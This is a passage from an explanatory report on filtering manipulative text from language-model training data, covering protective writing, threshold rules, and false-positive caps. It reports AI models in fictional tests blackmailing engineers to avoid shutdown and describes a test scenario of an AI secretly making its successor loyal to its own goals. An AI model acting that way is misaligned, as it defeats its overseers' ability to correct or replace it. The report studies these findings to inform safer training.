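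| Training text | No correction | Weak steering | Strong steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after each correction. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model's general language ability. Steering worked less well when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%.

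Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. It represents each concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than independent directions, so some must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, written as a vector of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is independent of all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. In a toy network, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced the difference. If a model has seen very little toxic text, suppressing its toxicity may therefore disturb unrelated abilities.

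Posts on 4chan are examples of abuse rather than writing about it, so the experiment supports keeping some scams at least as much as it supports keeping warnings. It is indirectly relevant to protective writing because, once a filter has removed most scams, warnings are one of the main sources from which a model can still learn what scammers say. A filter that removes both could leave the model with a poor concept of manipulation. It is unknown whether a model can learn that concept as well from descriptions of scams as from real ones.

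### Whether the disapproval gets through

A person who reads a scam warning learns how the scam works and that it is wrong. There is some evidence that language models can learn the content of a warning without the disapproval.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) further trained models on documents that described a claim and flagged it as false. The models came to believe the claim. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports that this happened even when the documents repeated the denial many times. Asked about a race between the singer Ed Sheeran and someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds, the models still expected Sheeran to win "by a massive margin". Specific corrections, such as naming the real Olympic champion, lowered the average belief rate across six claims, but only to 39.9%.

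Something similar can happen with conduct. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained models on material with warnings attached, such as code with a note not to use it because it was vulnerable. The models reproduced the material 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained without the warnings, a difference that could be due to chance. Enkhbayar also found that describing an action and performing it activated overlapping features in the model.

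Real protective writing may work better than these labels. In *gabeorosan's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gabeorosan describes an informal follow-up in which models mostly ignored a flat statement that a document was false, but believed its claims significantly less when a credible expert rejected them or the text attributed them to a known fiction author. A police warning or an investigation that quotes a lawyer is more like the expert's rebuttal than a bare label. However, in a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers describes rough early tests with retracted scientific papers. Some models repeated a paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, although they could report the retraction when asked about the paper itself. Such cases are hard to interpret because some copies of the papers lack the retraction notice.

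*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing experiment to a test of protective writing, and its result was more encouraging. The researchers scored web pages for safety and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They had a language model rewrite mildly harmful pages to explain the risks. From the worst pages, it wrote dialogues in which somebody refuses a harmful request, then turned these into articles on why the conduct is wrong. The subjects included fraud and deception. After pretraining, every model received ordinary safety training and then further training on mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The researchers then counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

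| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| All the original pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests, and adding text that explained harm made it less likely to. This fits the argument for keeping protective writing, but the added text was synthetic and written to improve safety, unlike most journalism and textbooks. The researchers also did not measure whether the model could recognise a scam.

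Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found a case where rewriting failed. They invented a world of drugs and their effects, and counted text as harmful only if it started from a bad outcome and named a drug that causes it. They trained small models on different versions of text about this world, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then tried to get around the refusals. After further training on harmless data, a model trained without the harmful text still answered 43.2% of harmful questions, because it could work out the answers from text on side effects. A model trained on harmful text rewritten to call the outcome dangerous answered 62.0%, because the rewritten text still named the drug.

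Removing every mention of a bad outcome nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The text on side effects is the closest thing in this world to a scam warning, since it describes a danger without recommending it. It helped the model with both harmless and harmful questions.

Whether a warning is worth keeping therefore depends on what the developer wants from the filter. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about a subject, as with the weapons filters described earlier, may have to remove accurate warnings too. This approach is less promising for manipulation, because a model that doesn't know how a scam works can't easily recognise one, and it can probably still flatter, frighten or mislead people using what it has learned from ordinary conversation and fiction.

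### Depictions of bad conduct

Protective writing often depicts bad behaviour in detail, which may teach a model to imitate it. The best evidence on this comes from Tice and colleagues' experiment with text about AI, mentioned earlier. They tested 6.9-billion-parameter models on 4,174 questions about what an AI should do. In one question, an AI designing its successor could follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals.

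The researchers swapped in other documents for those their blocklist flagged, to keep the corpus the same size. Synthetic stories about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of one model's training text. These stories addressed the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
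|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The second row favours removal, since the text that Tice and colleagues took out included critical writing. Anthropic has explained the behaviour of one of its own models in a similar way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. On this view, a critic who describes a scheming machine to condemn it may still give a model an example to imitate.

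The good examples had a much larger effect than removal, though, and many of them described an AI that considers a harmful action, explains why it is wrong and decides against it. A model trained only on filtered text would have seen few such decisions. If the same is true of manipulation, an article about a manager who considers a false countdown clock and rejects it could be more useful to a model than no article. An ethics case that ends with open questions might help less, because nobody in it makes the better choice.

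Scam warnings may also encourage less imitation than stories about AI do. Tice and colleagues told their models that they were AI assistants, so stories about AI systems applied directly to the role the models were playing. A bank's warning describes a human criminal and addresses the potential victim. A model playing a helpful assistant seems less likely to imitate the criminal, although it might if a user asked it to write a sales script.

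One of the researchers has said they don't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. The researcher expects filtered models to understand AI much less well, which could make them worse at helping with safety research and at advising policymakers and the public about the risks. A poorer understanding of manipulation would matter too, since people ask chatbots whether a message is a scam.

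### Whether other text can take its place

A filter rarely removes all the writing on a subject. If it removes 40% of scam warnings, a model may still learn nearly as much from the remaining 60%, especially since police forces and banks repeat each other's advice. The loss is harder to make up for if the filter removes almost all of one kind of writing, such as ethics cases that present the manipulator's reasoning.

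Longpre and colleagues' other experiments show that the remaining data can sometimes make up for a removed source. They removed one source at a time from the Pile, a corpus of 22 collections, and tested the resulting models on questions from several fields. Removing academic writing raised performance on academic questions by about 2%, while removing a general web crawl lowered it by about 6%. The researchers suspect that the web and books cover enough academic material to replace the academic writing. But removing PubMed, a collection of medical research, lowered performance on biomedical questions by about 6%, so the rest of the corpus could not fully replace that source.

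Scam warnings are more like the academic writing in that other texts cover the same subject, including news reports, court judgments, novels and forum posts. Longpre and colleagues removed sources by name, so text on the same subject elsewhere in the corpus survived. But if a manipulation filter responds to the wording of scams, it will also remove many of the news reports and forum posts that could have replaced the warnings.

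Synthetic text might also substitute for critical writing. Tice and colleagues trained another model on filtered text plus the good examples, and on their questions it did about as well as the model trained on those examples and all the original AI discussion. This is the clearest evidence that critical writing can be replaced. But the questions tested how an AI should act, and a model trained on synthetic stories would not necessarily learn what a new parcel-delivery scam looks like.

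### Whether later training can restore it

Developers train a model further after pretraining, usually on examples of good answers and refusals. If this training teaches the model everything it would have learned from protective writing, wrongly removing that writing does little harm.

Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that later training may not make up for what a filter removes from pretraining data. They trained models on labelled examples for identifying toxic text before testing them on that task, and the models pretrained on filtered data still did worse. Models also did worse when their pretraining text came from a different year than the test, even after extensive further training on text from the right period. Scams change quickly, so a model pretrained without recent warnings might have the same difficulty with new scams.

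Li, Tang and colleagues compared the two stages more directly. After each passage of training text, they inserted a short judgement of whether the passage was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. A model that received these judgements only in later training identified 80% of unsafe responses, compared with 91%, at a small loss of precision, for one that also received them in pretraining. The gap narrowed as models grew, and the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, so the gap may be small or absent in the much larger models that companies sell.

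Rathi and Radford's experiment with medical text suggests the opposite. They trained one of their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on the full corpus, another of the same size on a corpus without medical documents, and a third on a corpus in which a blank marker replaced each medical word or word fragment. They then taught all three to chat, trained them to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions of both kinds.

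The model trained with medical words blanked out learned best to refuse health questions. It refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents learned the rule badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The first result might suggest that a model can learn to refuse a topic without reading about it, but this may not apply to most proposed manipulation filters, including the one considered here, because they remove whole documents.

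Rathi and Radford suggest why their result differs from those for toxic language. A model trained without medical terms can recognise a health question by its unfamiliar words, and it can pass the test by refusing everything unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly consists of words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, so recognising it depends on how the words are used. Manipulation is similar. Phrases such as "only two left", "trust me" and "act now" also appear in honest shops, novels and family emails, so a filter can't make them unfamiliar to the model.

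A further test supports this explanation. The filtered models separated medical from non-medical words nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but they were worse at separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Telling a scam from a warning about it also means making a distinction within one subject, and a model that refused to discuss either would be little help to someone who had just received a suspicious message.

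Developers who notice the problem late may still benefit from adding good examples. Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout. After the usual later training, the model that saw them late made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that had seen them throughout. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, likewise found that models were often most robust when measures such as rewriting harmful text began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining. When the measures began earlier, though, the models separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in their internal activity.

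Ordinary later training was less effective in Tice and colleagues' experiment. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The safety examples in this later training mostly concerned misuse by users, not the deception and power-seeking in the test. Anthropic reports more success with training material chosen for the problem. Gulf News quotes it as saying that demonstrations of good behaviour were not enough, and that its best methods taught Claude why the bad behaviour was wrong. A developer could probably do the same for manipulation, but would have to know what the model had failed to learn.

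### Who disappears from the corpus

A filter can also change which people appear in a model's training data, which may matter even if the model's skills don't suffer. Stranisci and Hardmeier's test of harm filters gives some idea of this effect. In five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, they identified mentions of people with Wikipedia pages, recorded each person's gender and origin, and checked which mentions each filter would remove.

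All five filters (two word lists and three classifiers) removed women's names at a higher rate than men's. The overall losses were mostly below 1%, but some differences were large. A classifier called Profanity Check removed 0.89% of mentions of Western women and 0.21% of mentions of Western men. The men whose names the filters removed had much the same occupations as men in the samples as a whole. Among Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Much of the difference may therefore come from removing pornography, and the researchers accept that this is not necessarily bad.

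What a model loses also depends on the filter. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another classifier, FastText, flagged as harmful. A developer who switches between them will remove different text, and perhaps exclude different people, even if the total amount removed is similar.

Most victims of fraud have no Wikipedia page, so these figures can't show who would disappear from the training data under a manipulation filter. They might include older people, migrants looking for work, and people who met someone online, since criminals target these groups and writing about scams often concerns them. If a filter removed victims' own accounts but kept the advertisements aimed at the same groups, a model would be trained on less about their experiences and relatively more of what other people want to sell them. A tester could check for this by recording who each document is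 about.

### The missing experiment

To measure the value of protective writing, researchers could train four models on corpora that differ only in what they leave out.

| | Protective writing kept | Protective writing removed |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative documents kept | Unfiltered model | Model without warnings |
| Manipulative documents removed | Model without scams | Model without either |

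The most useful comparison is between the two models in the bottom row. A perfect filter would produce the model trained on warnings but not scams, and a filter that can't distinguish warnings from scams would produce the model trained on neither. Comparing the models in the top row would show whether warnings still help a model that has read many real scams.

The researchers would have to replace whatever they removed, as Tice and colleagues did, so that no model was trained on less text. The replacements should also be similar in kind, such as a police notice about road safety for a police warning about fraud, or a textbook chapter on memory for one on persuasion. Otherwise a model might do worse just because it was trained on less formal writing. The researchers would also need to search widely for protective writing to remove, because a few thousand warnings left in the data might teach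 the model most of what it needed.

One set of tests would measure how well each model spots manipulation. It should contain scams that appeared after the researchers collected the corpus, honest messages that resemble them, and matched pairs of warnings and manuals. The researchers would have to report recall and the false-positive rate together, as they would for a filter.

Other tests would measure how readily each model manipulates people. Volunteers could discuss a purchase or an investment with a model told to persuade them. Raters who did not know which model it was would count false claims, appeals to groundless fears and other manipulative tactics. Researchers would tell the model to persuade honestly in some conversations and by any means in others. Comparing the two kinds of conversation would help to separate a model's ability to manipulate from its willingness. Models too small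 to hold a convincing conversation could choose between an honest and a manipulative reply, much as in Tice and colleagues' questions.

The researchers should run all the tests before and after the usual later training, and again after unrelated training, such as the mathematics training Maini and colleagues used. A difference that disappeared after ordinary safety training would matter much less to a developer than one that lasted.

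The amount of computing required is a serious obstacle. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI chip, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs to see how much results varied by chance. Training each of the four models three times at that size would take about 240,000 hours. Smaller models would need less computing, but Li, Tang and colleagues' results suggest that small models depend more on pretraining for this kind of skill, so testing them might overstate the loss for large models.

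The effect could also be too small to detect if protective writing is only 0.2% of the corpus. Researchers could train another model with that share raised to 1%, about the share of good examples that made a large difference in Tice and colleagues' work. If even that had no effect on spotting scams or manipulating users, developers would have little reason to protect such writing for the sake of the model's behaviour. If it made the model better at spotting scams but also more likely to use their methods, developers would have to decide how much added risk of manipulation to accept for better detection.

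## How the false-positive rate should limit the threshold

A developer who knows a filter's error rates still has to choose a threshold. Suppose a team tests a scorer at three thresholds, on two strata of protective writing and a sample of manipulative documents, and gets these invented results:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate on scam warnings | False-positive rate on textbook chapters |
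|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 22% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 9% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 3% | 4% |

The developer could choose the threshold by capping the false-positive rate in every stratum, by assigning a weight to each kind of error, by training a model at each threshold and comparing the results, or by favouring recall and accepting more false positives. These rules can lead to different thresholds for the same scorer.

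### A cap in every stratum

A false-positive cap is the highest false-positive rate that the developer will accept in a stratum. The developer rejects every threshold that breaks a cap, then picks the one with the highest recall from the rest:

maximise R(t), subject to Fₖ(t) ≤ cₖ for every stratum k

Here R(t) is the recall at threshold t, Fₖ(t) is the false-positive rate in stratum k, and cₖ is the cap for that stratum. Raising the threshold can't increase recall or any false-positive rate, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that meets every cap. With a cap of 5% on both strata, only the 0.9 threshold meets both caps, and at that threshold the filter misses 42% of the manipulative documents.

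This rule prevents a low overall rate from hiding the loss of a whole kind of writing. The developer also doesn't have to estimate how common each kind is in the corpus, or how much harm a manipulative document does. But the rule puts no limit on how much recall the developer gives up. If the false-positive rate on textbooks were 5.1% at a threshold of 0.9, the developer would have to reject that threshold too, no matter how many scams the filter caught.

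Statisticians call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed that if the threshold is set using the observed false-positive rate alone, the true rate often exceeds the limit. They simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold at which the observed rate was no more than 5%. The true rate was below 5% in only about half the cases, because the observed rate at such a threshold is right at the limit, and a sample is about as likely to understate the true rate as to overstate it. Splitting the data into five parts and averaging the results did no better.

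Their solution is to leave a margin. The team scores n documents that it should keep and that played no part in training the scorer, then sets the threshold so that the filter removes only m of them. The chance that the true rate exceeds the cap c is then at most

Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing from i = 0 to m

The team uses the largest m that keeps this chance acceptably small. With 1,000 documents, a 5% cap and a 2.5% risk of being wrong, m is 36, so the observed rate must be at most 3.6%. The formula already accounts for the team choosing the threshold on the same documents. If there are several strata, the team finds a threshold for each and uses the highest.

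Suppose the two strata in the example contain 1,000 independent documents each. At a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes 30 warnings and 40 textbook chapters, so only the chapters exceed the limit of 36. The true rate for chapters could be as high as 5.4%, so the team can't claim with confidence that any of the three thresholds meets the cap. It could try a threshold slightly above 0.9 or collect more chapters. If the filter removed 80 out of 2,000 chapters, still 4%, the upper limit on the true rate would fall just below 5%.

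### A price on each error

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a document is manipulative, V the cost of losing a document worth keeping, and H the cost of keeping a manipulative one. If correct decisions cost nothing, removing the document has an expected cost of (1 − p)V and keeping it has an expected cost of pH. Removal is at least as cheap when

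(1 − p)V ≤ pH, or p ≥ V ÷ (V + H)

If removing a warning is as bad as keeping a scam, the developer should remove every document that is at least 50% likely to be manipulative. If removing a warning is nine times as bad, the cut-off rises to 90%.

Elkan advises measuring all harms and benefits from the same baseline. For a filter, the baseline could be a corpus without the document in question. Keeping a warning then counts as a benefit, keeping a scam counts as a harm, and removing either counts as zero. A developer who counted each removed warning as a harm and each kept warning as a benefit would count the same value twice.

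The earlier invented corpus had 5 million manipulative documents and 2 million protective ones. Suppose the protective documents are 1.8 million scam warnings and 200,000 textbook chapters. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 removes another 1.15 million manipulative documents, along with 108,000 warnings and 20,000 chapters. That is worthwhile unless losing a protective document is at least nine times as bad as keeping a manipulative one. Lowering it again to 0.5 removes 550,000 more manipulative documents and 276,000 more protective ones, which is worthwhile only if losing a protective document is less than about twice as bad. A developer who thought the two errors equally bad would therefore choose 0.5 and lose 35% of the textbook chapters. Counting mistakes on ordinary text would favour a higher threshold, but there are so few chapters that they would still barely affect the choice.

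Supporters of this rule can fairly reply that a cap also implies a relative value for protective and manipulative documents, which the developer never has to state. On these figures, someone who insists on 0.9 is treating one protective document as worth at least nine manipulative ones. But nobody knows the real values of V and H. Finding them would require something like the four-model experiment described earlier, and they probably differ between a police warning that fifty sites have copied and a unique ethics case.

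The scores must also be accurate probabilities. The scikit-learn software library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* says that a developer can use Elkan's cut-off directly only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the documents it scores at 0.8, for example, really are manipulative.

Scorers often learn from data in which manipulative documents are much more common than in a corpus. Elkan gives a correction for this:

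p′ = b′(p − pb) ÷ (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

Here b is the share of manipulative documents in the training data, b′ is their share in the corpus, p is the original probability and p′ is the corrected one. If half the training documents were manipulative but only 0.5% of the corpus is, a document that scores 0.9 has only a 4.3% chance of being manipulative. For a 90% chance, it would need to score above 0.999.

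The correction assumes that the harmless documents in the training data resemble those in the corpus, which is untrue if the developer trained the scorer on hard negatives. A scorer can also be calibrated overall but wrong about one kind of writing. For example, 90% of the documents with a corrected probability of 0.9 might be manipulative, even though nearly all the police documents in that group are warnings. A developer who used the cost rule would remove these warnings without noticing the error, but a cap on the false-positive rate for that stratum would reveal it.

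### Training a model at each threshold

Developers ultimately care about the model, so they could train one at each threshold and compare them. Chen and colleagues did this at Anthropic with their filter for weapons information. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered text, drawing the filtered text from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. They compared the models on dangerous knowledge and on five harmless subjects: prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science.

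They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived the filter:

(accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

At the chosen threshold of 0.939, the model lost a third of this advantage on dangerous knowledge and had no significant loss on the harmless subjects. Natural science was the harmless subject most at risk, because an aggressive filter also removes ordinary chemistry and biology.

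The best argument for training models on the filtered data is that a test on labelled documents alone would have led these researchers to choose the wrong filter. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on their synthetic documents but failed as a second filtering step on the real corpus. The model trained on the result had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained without any filter. The researchers therefore used only a small fine-tuned classifier, which had come second on the synthetic documents.

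However, comparing trained models reveals only the losses that the developer tests for. Chen and colleagues had no reason to test whether their models could spot a scam or explain what was wrong with a misleading sales technique, but a developer filtering for manipulation would need to. Chen and colleagues also checked samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of content they wanted to remove. This suggests that the filter was precise, but it doesn't show what share of a small category of harmless writing the filter removed.

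Training a model at each threshold would also be expensive. EleutherAI trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models for its research on biological weapons under a computing contract worth $476,000. A developer who compared many thresholds with one model each might also choose one that did well by chance. It would be more practical to find a threshold that meets the caps, then train a few models to check whether filtering at that threshold makes them less manipulative.

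### Removing too much on purpose

Several research teams have deliberately favoured recall. EleutherAI's researchers say they preferred over-filtering to missing dangerous documents. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from their list, without a classifier check, which eliminated 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus. On a test set made up mostly of biology papers, the list caught 98% of the target documents with a precision of 58%. The published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 54% of the harmless documents in that set.

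Over-removal did little measurable damage to the trained models. Their average score on four tests of general ability fell from 56.1% to 55.5%, while their average on two tests of dangerous knowledge fell from 39.7% to 29.9%. When the researchers added the classifier to clear some of the flagged documents, the general score rose to 57.4% and the dangerous-knowledge score rose only to 30.5%. Over-removal therefore had little advantage over a more careful filter.

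In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) experimented with medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their filter removed a fifth of the corpus, including 99% of the medical documents, with a precision of 0.45. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall would have left 15% of the medical documents in place, and they cite evidence that a model learns a subject quickly if even a few documents on it get through. Rathi and Radford likewise found that an imprecise filter can work if the developer sets it to remove a lot of text and trains a large enough model, though the model loses more of its other abilities.

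Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models predicted general web text slightly better than unfiltered ones, but did worse on biology questions at all four model sizes. A general test would have missed these side effects because they appeared in a subject neighbouring the filtered material. For a manipulation filter, the neighbouring subject is protective writing.

To suppress medical knowledge further, the same researchers trained the model to become worse at predicting some of the removed documents, which they selected with a much stricter cut-off. Training the model this way on a harmless document would do more damage than just removing it, so they set the cut-off at 0.75, where precision was 0.94 and recall only 0.51. A developer should therefore choose the threshold based on what will happen to the flagged documents, even if the classifier stays the same.

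Chen and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Glarou and Jaggi all tried to filter out knowledge, and there are good reasons to doubt that their tolerance for over-removal suits manipulation. EleutherAI's researchers tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that these did not consistently resist harmful further training better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the other evidence on toxic text.

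Manipulation involves both knowledge and tendencies. A few missed documents might teach a model the script of a particular bank scam, but they would add little to what it learns about flattery and false urgency from ordinary writing. Raising recall from 81% to 92% therefore probably matters less for a general manipulation filter than for a weapons filter. Removing too much probably does more harm than it would with a weapons filter, because protective writing may help a model recognise manipulation. A developer who wants to remove working scam scripts and phishing templates has a stronger reason to favour recall, provided the filter can target them separately.

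Tice and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They targeted behaviour rather than knowledge and also favoured recall, yet still reduced harmful choices. But they were testing whether text about AI affects a model's conduct, so they needed to remove nearly all of it. They say their rule-based filter is probably unsuitable for training a commercial model.

A filter with Glarou and Jaggi's recall and precision would remove about 4.95 million of the 5 million manipulative documents in the invented corpus, along with 6.05 million that it should have kept. The false-positive rate for the whole corpus would be only about 0.6%, even if those 6.05 million included all 2 million pieces of protective writing.

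### How high the caps should be

Nobody has shown how much protective writing a model can lose without harm, so 5% is only an example. A developer can get some guidance by comparing removal rates with those for similar documents on other subjects. If a filter removes 0.5% of police notices about road safety and 9% of police warnings about fraud, most of the difference is probably due to the subject. A cap should limit that extra loss.

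The team can also check how much recall a looser cap would gain. To show this, Tong and colleagues designed a graph of the upper and lower limits for recall at each cap. In the example, raising the cap from 5% to 14% on both strata gains 23 percentage points of recall, but raising it from 14% to 35% gains only 11 more, so a developer might reasonably accept a cap of 14% but not 35%.

A cap is useful only if the team can check that the filter meets it. If the web contains just 150 suitable ethics cases and the filter keeps them all, the team can be 95% confident only that the true false-positive rate is below about 2%, so it couldn't verify a 1% cap on that stratum. The team should use the tuning part of the test set to work out which caps are feasible, write them down, and then run the final check on the sealed part. If it set the caps after seeing the final results, it would be tempted to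 choose ones that the filter already met.

Different strata can have different caps. Losing 10% of ethics cases probably matters more than losing 10% of scam warnings, because the warnings repeat each other more. But a developer shouldn't set a looser cap for textbooks just because the scorer does badly on them.

Ordinary text needs by far the strictest cap, since removing 5% of it would delete almost 50 million documents from the invented corpus. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, includes a cautious way to estimate precision when harmful text is rare. It combines the lower confidence limit for recall, R, with the upper limit for the false-positive rate, F:

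lowest plausible precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F)

where b is the share of harmful text. Suppose that 0.5% of a corpus is manipulative, recall is at least 75%, and a filter makes no mistakes on 299 ordinary documents, so that its false-positive rate on them could still be 1%. Its precision could then be as low as 27%, even though the team saw no mistakes at all.

A developer might also set a different threshold for each document format, using automatic labels such as those in *Organize the Web*. A threshold of 0.9 for anything that looks like a textbook and 0.7 for everything else would protect textbook chapters without weakening the rest of the filter. It would also let through more manuals that teach manipulation in a textbook style, so the developer would have to measure recall separately for each format.

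Some developers will object that a few difficult documents should not determine the threshold for a whole corpus. The tradeoff partly supports them, because raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 saves 128,000 protective documents but leaves another 1.15 million manipulative ones in the corpus. They are right about contested documents and mined hard negatives, and no cap should apply to the error rates on those.

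The objection is much weaker when a stratum is a fair sample of one kind of writing, including the easy documents. If a filter removes 14% of a fair sample of textbook chapters on persuasion, it will probably remove about 14% of such chapters throughout the corpus. The developer should then keep the cap and look for a way to meet it without raising the threshold for every document.

### When no threshold is good enough

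Sometimes no threshold meets the caps, or the only one that does misses too many manipulative documents. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a project to remove leaked test questions from training data. The researchers decided in advance that at least 90% of the items they removed must be genuine leaks. They tried a range of similarity thresholds but chose none, because their cautious estimate of precision was 21% at best. When they checked 59 of the items that the loosest threshold would have removed, 52 were not leaks.

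A second reviewer could help make a filter usable when it wrongly flags too many documents. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 0.7 and has a stronger model read every flagged document. This model clears 70% of the protective documents the scorer wrongly flagged, but also mistakenly clears 5% of the manipulative ones.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate on scam warnings | False-positive rate on textbook chapters |
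|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9 alone | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| Threshold of 0.7 with reviewer | 77% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

Both filters have observed false-positive rates below a 5% cap, but the one with the reviewer catches far more manipulative documents. The reviewer also has relatively little to read. In the invented corpus, the scorer would flag about 4.2 million manipulative and protective documents. If it also flagged 0.1% of ordinary text, the reviewer would read about 5.2 million documents, or roughly 0.5% of the corpus.

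If the test set contains 1,000 documents in each stratum, the filter with the reviewer removes 27 warnings and 42 chapters. The upper confidence limits are 3.9% and 5.6%, so the filter still fails on chapters. The team would need about 3,000 chapters to show that a rate of 4.2% is below the cap, and the web may not have that many independent ones. Improving the reviewer might be easier. If it cleared 75% of the wrongly flagged chapters, the filter would remove 35 out of 1,000 and pass.

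The team should measure these rates by running both stages on complete, real documents, since a reviewer may share the scorer's weaknesses.

A developer can also exempt trusted sources, such as police forces, consumer agencies and publishers of free textbooks. This takes little work and would prevent some of the most embarrassing mistakes. But a trusted newspaper may publish advertisements written to look like articles, readers may post scams in the comments, and criminals may take over an old government web address. A hand-compiled list will also tend to favour large, English-speaking organisations over small charities and victims' own blogs.

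Exemptions can also make the test results misleading, because the team may have used a similar list to find its test documents. Suppose the filter removes 9% of warnings from publishers not on the trusted list and none from trusted publishers. If trusted publishers wrote 60% of the warnings in the test set but only 20% of those in the corpus, the measured false-positive rate is 3.6%, while the true rate across the corpus is 7.2%. The team should therefore report the rate for unlisted publishers separately.

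A false positive does less harm when the flagged document is rewritten instead of deleted. Maini and colleagues wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible, so they gave each page the higher of two classifiers' scores. The models they tried for scoring sometimes made absurd mistakes. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a high score for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure, and another flagged Christmas worksheets for small children as illegal activity. Deleting such pages would lose all their content, whereas rewriting them would probably keep most of it.

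The method is less suitable for scam warnings. Maini and colleagues told the model to make every sentence safe even out of context. A scammer's line such as "move your money to a safe account" can't meet that standard, so the rewritten warning would probably lose the words that readers most need to recognise. Their early prompts also produced rewrites that omitted important details. A developer would need different instructions, for example to keep the quotation and explain immediately that it comes from a scammer.

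Another option is to keep the documents and label them. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text during pretraining. When the model later wrote an answer, software discarded the half of the possible continuations that seemed most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, this reduced the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled to about 8%, even after the unrelated mathematics training. The figure was about 30% when they added the marker only during later training.

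Wrongly labelling a fraud warning could do a different kind of damage, because the model might learn to avoid the language such warnings use. Someone who asked it what a fake bank call sounds like could then get a vague answer. Glarou and Jaggi needed high precision for a similar reason when they trained a model against selected text. A developer who uses markers should therefore set separate caps on wrongly labelled documents.

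Developers can also remove or mask only the flagged passages. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning web text, notes that systems that keep or reject whole documents lose good writing on messy pages. Its software deletes unwanted lines, such as menus, and rejects a document only if this removes more than 5% of the text. A manipulation filter with the same limit would reject the fraud agency's page that consists mostly of a scam script. Masking the script during training, as Rathi and Radford did with medical words, would keep the page in the corpus.

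If none of these methods works, the developer can narrow the filter's target. A scorer that can't tell a persuasion textbook from a manual for dishonest salespeople may still recognise fake bank emails and fraudulent job offers. The developer could remove only those and leave the manuals in. The developer would have to set a new threshold and test the narrower filter on every stratum again, because the police warning in Taiwan also looked like a fraudulent job offer.
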